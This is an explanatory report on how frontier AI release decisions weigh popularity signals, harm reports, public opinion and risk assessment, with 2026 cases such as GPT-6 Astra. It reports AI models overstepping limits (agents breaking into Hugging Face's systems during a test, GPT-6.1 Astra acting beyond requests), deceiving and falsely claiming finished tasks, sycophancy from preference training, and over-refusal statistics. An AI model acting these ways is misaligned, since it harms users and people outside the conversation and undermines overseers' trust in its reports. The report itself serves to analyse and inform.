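# Public and user input in safety decisions about frontier AI model releases

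## How a frontier model release is decided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each new model, the company that builds it (the developer) makes release decisions: whether to offer it to everyone, offer it only to some people, withhold it, or withdraw it later. Many people outside the company want a say in these decisions. Users rate models, complain about them and sometimes petition to keep them. The wider public, including people who have never used a chatbot, has views about how much danger is tolerable. Developers and regulators collect some of this input and ignore some of it, and it isn't obvious how much any of it should count.

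Releasing a frontier model differs from launching most products because nobody can list in advance what people will do with it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems built for particular jobs. They also judge that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are still immature. So a developer has incomplete evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and it keeps learning after release, partly from its users.

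Since 2023, the leading developers have published their procedures in safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first that September, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks in their laws. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR found that the policies commonly include tests during training and before and after deployment, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight. Two of the frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also name the people who decide.

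### The steps of a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model typically goes from internal use to outside testing, small user trials, a limited preview and then general release. The developer then monitors it and occasionally withdraws it. Developers skip or reorder these steps as they see fit.

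Employees get the model first, and even this internal use can affect outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any customer being involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for both internal use and release. Executives approve internal use with advice from the company's internal safety group.

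Outside specialists may then test the model. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The developer largely chooses when to commission them. OpenAI commits to them when it thinks a release warrants the extra testing and a suitable tester is available. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced a closer arrangement in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. OpenAI still makes the release decision, informed by their findings.

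Product teams, meanwhile, try out versions on small groups of users, usually through an A/B test, in which the team gives two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares how they respond. Safety frameworks have little to do with this step. OpenAI applies its framework to every new frontier model it plans to release, but to an update only if it could plausibly reach a level of danger that existing safeguards don't address. A change to a chatbot's tone would ordinarily fall outside the framework and go through the normal product process, where user preference is the natural thing to measure.

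The next step is the limited preview. It begins a staged release, in which a developer gives access first to a few users and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent case. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release in the summer of 2026 because it suspected that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. On 1 September, it confirmed the suspicion in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and afterwards to more defenders through an access programme. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access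 to Astra that week therefore depended on who the users were and what they wanted it for.

Executives decide whether to approve general release, which opens the model to the developer's ordinary customers. The developer then monitors the model. With Astra, automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. People also supply evidence, and OpenAI lists support tickets, reporting forms, journalists and regulators among the ways it may learn of a safety incident.

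The rules for withdrawing a model are the least detailed. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working, and its board can reverse a decision. But the framework has no separate procedure for withdrawing a model that people have come to rely on.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's formal release process includes a review by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Staff test the model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, a level fixed in advance that triggers safeguards or stops a release. If it has, another report covers the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions.

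The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse the outcome. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays to models on two occasions. These requests are evidence of oversight, but requesting a delay is milder than refusing a release, and it is hard to know from two requests what would happen if a chief executive insisted. The arrangement may change, since Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as of August 2026.

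Anthropic's procedure is similar. Its experts draft a Risk Report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version log (2026).

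These reports appear every three to six months rather than with each launch. If a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of how the model changes the most recent risk analysis.

Government officials comment on risks, receive reports of serious incidents and enforce the law, but they do not make the final decision under either company's framework. For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the company's handling of large-scale risks.

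The evidence that reaches these people is mostly technical. OpenAI's advisory group bases its judgement on the model's capabilities, the harms they could lead to, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already create. That list does not include user ratings, subscription numbers or opinion polls, though user reports count as evidence of whether safeguards work in use. A chief executive can still weigh popularity, because the rules specify what the advisers must examine but do not limit what the decision-maker may consider. Anthropic undertakes to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, and a model's usefulness to the people who like it would belong in that explanation.

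### Five kinds of input

Arguments about releases often treat one kind of evidence as if it were another. Five kinds need separate names.

A popularity signal is any measure of how much users like or use a model, such as ratings, votes or subscriptions. A harm report is a user's or bystander's account of something a model did that caused harm or could have caused it. Public opinion is what a representative sample of people say when asked without special preparation. Considered public judgement is what a cross-section of people conclude after receiving information and discussing it. Risk assessment estimates societal risk, which is the probability and severity of harm to people in general, including those who never use the model.

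Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, which is warmer in conversation than its predecessor and much better at finding flaws in software. A month into a limited preview, the results might look like this (the model and figures are invented).

| Input | Question | Answer for Heron | Decision it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity signals | Do users like it? | In an A/B test, 68% prefer it to the old model | General release |
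| Harm reports | What went wrong? | 31 reports, several from people whom Heron praised for stopping prescribed medicine | Repair the flattery first |
| Public opinion | What do people say they want? | 61% of a representative sample want powerful models held back until a government has tested them | Delay |
| Considered public judgement | What do people conclude once informed? | After two weekends of hearings, 70 of 100 panel members support release if hospitals and utilities get early access to fix their systems | Staged release |
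| Risk assessment | How likely and how bad could the harm be? | A 1-in-100 chance each year that attackers use Heron to shut down a large hospital network | Withhold the hacking ability |

All five answers can be accurate at once. The users who preferred Heron were judging their own conversations, and a pleasant conversation is not evidence about the safety of a hospital network. The poll respondents may never have heard that the same ability helps hospitals repair their systems, while the panel had heard this and reached a different conclusion.

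Harm reports are a poor guide to rare, severe risks. If the chance of a hospital attack is 1 in 100 per year, spread evenly over the year, Heron has about a 99.9 percent chance of getting through its first month without one. A model with no such risk would be certain to get through, so a month without an attack barely helps distinguish the dangerous model from the safe one. OpenAI accepts the general point in its framework, noting that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

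### Users and the public

Users are the people who operate a model themselves, and the public is everyone, including users. The difference matters because a model can harm people who don't use it. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues adopt defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, whether or not they are customers. OpenAI likewise counts as severe any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The dangers it tracks include cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could harm people who don't have an account.

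Safeguards also affect users and non-users differently. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A programmer whose task stops halfway notices immediately and may well complain, but a patient never finds out that the same check stopped an attacker from closing their hospital. Feedback from users, even a large number of them, will therefore tend to reflect the disruption such a safeguard causes and miss most of its benefit.

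Other harms mainly put users at risk. Heron's flattery, for example, is most likely to harm the person in the conversation, who may also have given it the highest rating.

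## What ratings, votes and usage measure

A developer can learn how much people like a model by asking them or by watching what they do. The simplest way to ask is with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The approval rate is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. Most people press neither button, so the rate describes a minority of conversations. Suppose the invented model Heron writes a million answers, and users rate 10,000 of them, 8,500 favourably. Its approval rate is 85 percent, but the developer has no rating for the other 990,000 answers.

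Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers to the same message and ask them to pick one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Because each person judges both answers, it doesn't matter that some people are generous and others strict. But the choice is only relative, so a bad answer can win if the other is worse.

An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions, and the team compares the two groups' ratings, message counts or cancellations. A difference too large to be luck must therefore come from the versions.

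Retention is the share of users who come back after a fixed time, such as 30 days. It reflects behaviour over weeks, so it is harder to raise with one charming answer. But people return because of habit, attachment or an employer's contract as well as satisfaction, and the figure doesn't show why the others left. App-store ratings, which average the stars that people give an app, are even cruder because they mix opinions of the model with opinions of the price, the login screen and earlier models.

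### How a voting leaderboard works

The main public leaderboard is Arena. A visitor types a message, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena.

Raw win rates would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains how the site first borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which recent games count for more, and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that each competitor's strength stays fixed, and it finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then:

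P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If Model A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. Model A should therefore win about 64 percent of votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

Only the difference between two Arena scores is meaningful. Arena calls the conversion to a chess-like scale "purely cosmetic", and adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. The scores could also stay the same if every model on the list became more dangerous at the same time.

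By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. By the formula, the leader would win only about 54 percent of votes against the tenth-placed model, so most users may barely notice the advantage that a developer advertises when its model ranks first.

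According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people casting those votes favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

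### What popularity signals are good for

Votes and ratings come from tasks that people bring to a model, including some that no tester thought of. They can also show that an update has made a product worse. In 2023, LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4 and found that the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. With that gap, the March version would win about 57 percent of votes between the two. The voters or the competing models might have changed in the meantime, so LMSYS brought the March version back, and it still did well in about 1,000 new votes.

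These signals are especially useful for finding over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because its safeguards are too broad. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined nearly 50,000 Arena contests, each with one message and two answers. He trained a classifier to sort the answers by whether the model refused and why. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, with losses and ties making up the rest. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, and refusals for technical reasons, such as having no live data, won 16 percent.

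Voters didn't seem to mind caution itself. Answers that gave an ethical warning and then did the task won 38 percent of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers. Voters were also more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. But many refusals followed requests that a moderation tool had not flagged, such as dark humour or questions about cheating in video games. A safety test containing only dangerous requests would not detect these refusals.

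User reactions can also help a developer refuse requests in ways that users dislike less. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Answers that gave general information without the details needed to act on it drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. A developer could adopt such answers without providing dangerous information.

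Developers also have a safety reason to pay attention to users irritated by refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how people choose between systems with strict and lax policies. It finds that strict refusals by the leading commercial models allow weaker open models to compete for risky requests, so some of the people a developer turns away will take the same request to a model with fewer safeguards. How much this matters depends on the request, since a weaker model may be able to write a rude joke but not plan a serious cyberattack.

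### When approval is also the training target

Developers also use people's choices to train models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A depends on the difference between the two scores, as in the leaderboard formula. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

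After this training, a high approval rating partly shows that the training worked. If people tend to reward long, confident or agreeable answers, the model gives more of them, and its ratings rise whether or not its answers have improved. One possible result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Measuring approval again cannot correct this, because the second measurement has the same bias.

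A public leaderboard can become part of this loop. Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models, and lets them test unreleased versions on its voters. A developer can therefore learn what the voters like before the voters judge the final version.

### The Llama 4 dispute and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta then released a different version to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version gave longer, more engaging answers in an expressive, emoji-filled style, and that users soon noticed the public version lacked this style.

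LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that this was a chat-optimised version and that it experimented with many versions. Heise also noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. Even so, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank was relying on votes for a model they couldn't download. In November 2026, the public version ranked 260th and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 95th.

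Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one company. They gathered records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site to work out who owned the unnamed models. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the weeks before the Llama 4 release, and Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could test many variants and publish only the best one's score.

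This practice inflates scores because every score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the benefit of picking the best of many variants, but report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

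LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated that a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, which would raise its win rate by less than two percentage points, and that even this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It added that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it.

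LMArena is right that new votes will remove the winner's advantage if the variants are equally good, since that advantage is luck. If the variants differ, the advantage lasts because the company has found the version that voters like most. LMArena regards that as a service to everyone, since a good benchmark helps people find the best model. That is true only if the qualities that win votes also make a model better, and the emoji-filled Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do.

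The two sides also disagreed about training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They then trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help a model do well on Arena-style questions, but not how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

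Each side had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and others. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every test result and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules still allow companies to test several variants anonymously and receive the results privately. But if a company releases a model after such a test, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers early access on the site must also confirm that it will release the same model.

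### Why users can like a dangerous model

Even a leaderboard that nobody could game would be poor evidence of safety, partly because voters select themselves. A company that listens mainly to enthusiasts may never hear from the people its model suits least. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from chosen age, ethnic and political groups, and weighted the results to match the census. Preferences differed most by age. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited samples are better. But *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also documents substantial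 disagreement between groups of voters on Arena itself.

Voters also judge immediately. In the data Pasch used, about 86 percent of conversations ended after a single message. If Heron praises a user for stopping a prescribed medicine, the user may rate the conversation highly that evening and fall ill a month later, but the company will still have the rating on record as a success.

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't see many of the errors in the reply. When Petrova and colleagues had people compare two models on "trust, ethics and safety", 65 percent of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent when people judged which model was better overall. The models may have been equally safe, but the researchers also suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people enough to judge safety. Participants chose their own topics, and few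 people test whether a chatbot will help with a crime.

Voters don't bear the harm that a model does to others, and an attacker will prefer the model that helps with the attack. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people's motives for asking made almost no difference to how they felt about a refusal. A developer therefore can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the model refused a novelist or a criminal. A more representative group of users wouldn't solve this, because each would still be rating their own conversation.

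### Comparing preference with safety

The most direct comparison comes from medicine, where the voters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 choices between unnamed models' answers to medical questions. They also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure.

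Across the 12 models with published figures, popularity has almost no relation to how often a model failed on harmlessness (the rank correlation is about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The most popular model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, failed in 18.0 percent of ratings. The second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2 percent, and the second least popular, Llama 3.3 70B, failed in 6.8 percent. The models did not all face the same questions, and some had more of the difficult tasks involving images, so the figures can't establish that one model is more dangerous than another.

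The individual votes avoid this problem, because each clinician compared two answers to the same question. They also reflect better on the voters than the paper's title suggests. In about 5,160 votes with full scores, clinicians rated the preferred answer more harmless than the other 54 percent of the time, equally harmless 42 percent and less harmless 4 percent. When they saw a difference in safety, they nearly always chose the safer answer. When they saw none, other qualities could decide the vote. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. A vote also doesn't show whether both answers were unsafe. These clinicians had to score safety explicitly, so ordinary users who simply pick an answer would probably notice less about safety.

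In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the safety ranking of 13 models depended on the test and scoring method. One model built for finance moved across nine places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking. A mismatch between a model's popularity and its score on a single safety test is therefore weak evidence, particularly for models near the middle.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it began ranking AI agents by what happens while they work, including how often users download the files they produce or express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to track failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Users can easily miss these failures, especially when the agent reports success.

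### What a trial without harm can prove

Suppose 100,000 people try a new model for a month, and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, such as ending up in hospital after following its advice. If each person has the same independent chance p of being harmed, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^100,000. The highest value of p that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

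(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/100,000

If 800 million people then used the model for a month, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 24,000 people harmed. The true number might be zero, but the trial can't rule out 24,000. To lower that upper limit to one person, the developer would need 2.4 billion people in the trial, three times as many as would use the model.

Even this limit holds only if trial users resemble later users and the developer hears about every case. If the developer hears about only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 30 in 100,000, or 240,000 people. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who never used the model and harm that takes longer than a month to appear.

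The same trial would measure popularity precisely. If all 100,000 people chose between the new model and the old one, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so even a 51 percent preference would be clear. But if an A/B test gave each model to 100,000 people, and the old model harmed one person while the new one harmed three, the developer would have no good statistical reason to think the new model was worse. Four cases would split at least that unevenly five times in eight by chance alone. If the difference were real, releasing the new model to 800 million people would harm 16,000 more of them each month than the old one would.

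## What a societal risk assessment measures

A user trial can only count harm to the people in it, but a societal risk assessment also has to cover people who never use the model. The assessor estimates how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be, multiplies the two, and adds up the results for everyone exposed:

Risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Here p₁ is the yearly probability of the first scenario, and s₁ is the total harm it would do to everyone it reached.

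Multiplying the size of a harm by how often it is expected to occur makes frequent small harms comparable with rare large ones. If a model's bad advice costs a million people $10 each every year, the harm is $10 million a year. A yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion cyberattack has the same expected harm, although in most years there would be no attack for anyone to complain about.

Developers measure only part of a model's effect on society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concentrates on severe harm in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), large-scale manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If two million people each lost $1,000 by following a chatbot's advice, they would lose $2 billion in total,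 but in two million separate incidents. Harm spread across many incidents like this, including most harm from chatbots flattering their users, would probably fall outside the definition.

### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware, using AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. The assessor breaks the scenario into steps and estimates each one with and without the model. Suppose that without AI the group would launch 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $100,000. The yearly damage would be $2 million. If the model lets the group launch 3,000 attacks and 3 percent succeed, the damage rises to $9 million, so the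 model adds $7 million. Researchers have built nine cybersecurity risk models in roughly this way. For disasters that have never happened, assessors may have to rely on expert guesses.

The next step is to test whether the model has the abilities that the scenario requires. A poor result can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good result doesn't prove that the model could carry out a real attack. A poor result may still understate the model's abilities, because testers often give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do.

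Testers next check the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the model despite its refusals, filters and monitoring. A high refusal rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If the safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 different wordings has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 27 percent, unless the attacker opens another account.

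The assessor then estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, adds a safety margin, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It estimates probability and severity for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still working out how to do so for manipulation, and expects to address that risk mainly by monitoring models after release.

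Comparing the result with OpenAI's thresholds is not straightforward, because its risk tiers mostly describe what a model can do. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework has no figure for the highest yearly probability of a disaster that the company would accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that leading developers generally rely on capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margins that regulators require. OpenAI does have one rule of thumb that works as a margin. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't show that the model hadn't.

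Finally, OpenAI decides whether to deploy the model. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy it unless it can add safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company may deploy the model and must record why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers rarely explain how they combine separate risks into an overall verdict. It isn't clear, for instance, whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block the release of a model that is safe in every other respect.

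OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts and "other stakeholders" when it assesses risks or judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Experts might stress-test the safeguards of a model approaching a new tier, or give the Safety Advisory Group an independent opinion on a planned release. Members of the public could presumably count as stakeholders, but the company doesn't commit to asking them.

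### Where user demand enters

User demand is not a factor in OpenAI's published test for accepting risk, and it can't lower the company's estimate of that risk. User complaints can raise the estimate if they reveal that a safeguard has failed.

If anything, popularity should raise the risk estimate. A model with 500 million users has more people following its advice than one with five million, and probably more criminals using it. OpenAI lists market analyses among its sources for risk assessment, and information about likely demand would help with this estimate.

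Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so demand for a model can more clearly influence its release decisions than OpenAI's. Anthropic could release the more useful of two models with the same remaining risk and hold back the other. OpenAI's acceptance test has no formal step for weighing benefits against risks.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases for some of the risks in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. User demand doesn't fit naturally in such an argument because it can't show that a model is safe, though it may show that withholding the model would have drawbacks.

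### When most users benefit and the expected effect is negative

A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how a popular model might do more harm than good. Suppose it has 100 million users. In a year, 98 million each gain $25 in saved time and useful advice, while the other two million each lose $225 by following bad advice. Together, users gain $2.45 billion and lose $0.45 billion, so their net benefit is $2 billion.

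Suppose there is also a 1-in-100 chance each year that attackers use Heron to shut down power stations and hospitals in a region of 100 million people, none of whom use Heron. The attack would do $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is 1 percent of that, or $3 billion a year, so releasing Heron has an expected net loss of $1 billion a year.

Ninety-eight percent of Heron's users are better off and have good reason to rate it highly, but each person in the region bears an expected loss of $30 a year and gets nothing in return.

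The result depends heavily on the probability of an attack, which is also the number that the assessor knows least about:

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected damage | Expected effect of release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $6 billion | −$4 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 1 in 150 | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 300 | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.3 billion | +$1.7 billion |

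Careful assessors could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and it would take a long time to learn from experience who was right. Heron would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an attack in the first case and a 99 percent chance in the second. The expected effect also depends on the damage estimate. With a 1-in-100 chance, it would turn positive if the attack caused less than $200 billion in damage.

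The developer can also change the probability of an attack. Suppose that removing Heron's hacking ability cuts that probability to 1 in 1,000 and reduces users' net benefit by a tenth, to $1.8 billion. The expected damage falls to $0.3 billion, so the expected effect is a gain of $1.5 billion, which is better than either full release or no release. Anthropic's chief executive argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

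The sum involves an implicit moral choice. It treats a gain to users as offsetting a loss to people who never agreed to the risk, and it values deaths in the same unit as saved time so that the two can be added. Someone who rejects either step could oppose releasing Heron even at 1 in 1,000.

### Three models that developers held back

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three decisions that kept models or features from people who might have wanted them.

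OpenAI restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it has the flaw-finding ability described above, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would help test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown.

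OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It was the first model the company had rated Critical. The most advanced cybersecurity features went to a few testers first, so many legitimate defenders had to wait too. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause more "friction" than it ultimately wanted, even in some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

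Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. But the assessment only partly overrode demand, since paying customers soon got most of what they wanted and the lasting restriction applied to the features an attacker would value most.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what the user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

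When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users lost an improvement. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new version to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human assistance. Its faults would also have mattered most in that kind of work, because a person who leaves an agent to work alone relies on it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did. Early users who saw only the finished work might have liked the model very much.

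The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but were less happy with how OpenAI made it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests. But he said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, and that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead regulation.

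Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. Nobody would ask whether it should sell the car. The comparison is a good argument for fixing a known fault before release, whatever customers want. But a carmaker can measure how often brakes fail and how many crashes result, and Baronchelli said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do in groups. OpenAI may have had good evidence for its decision, but outsiders couldn't work out the probability or severity of harm from what it published.

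In November, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It separately delayed the start of training for its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Amodei wanted to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety".

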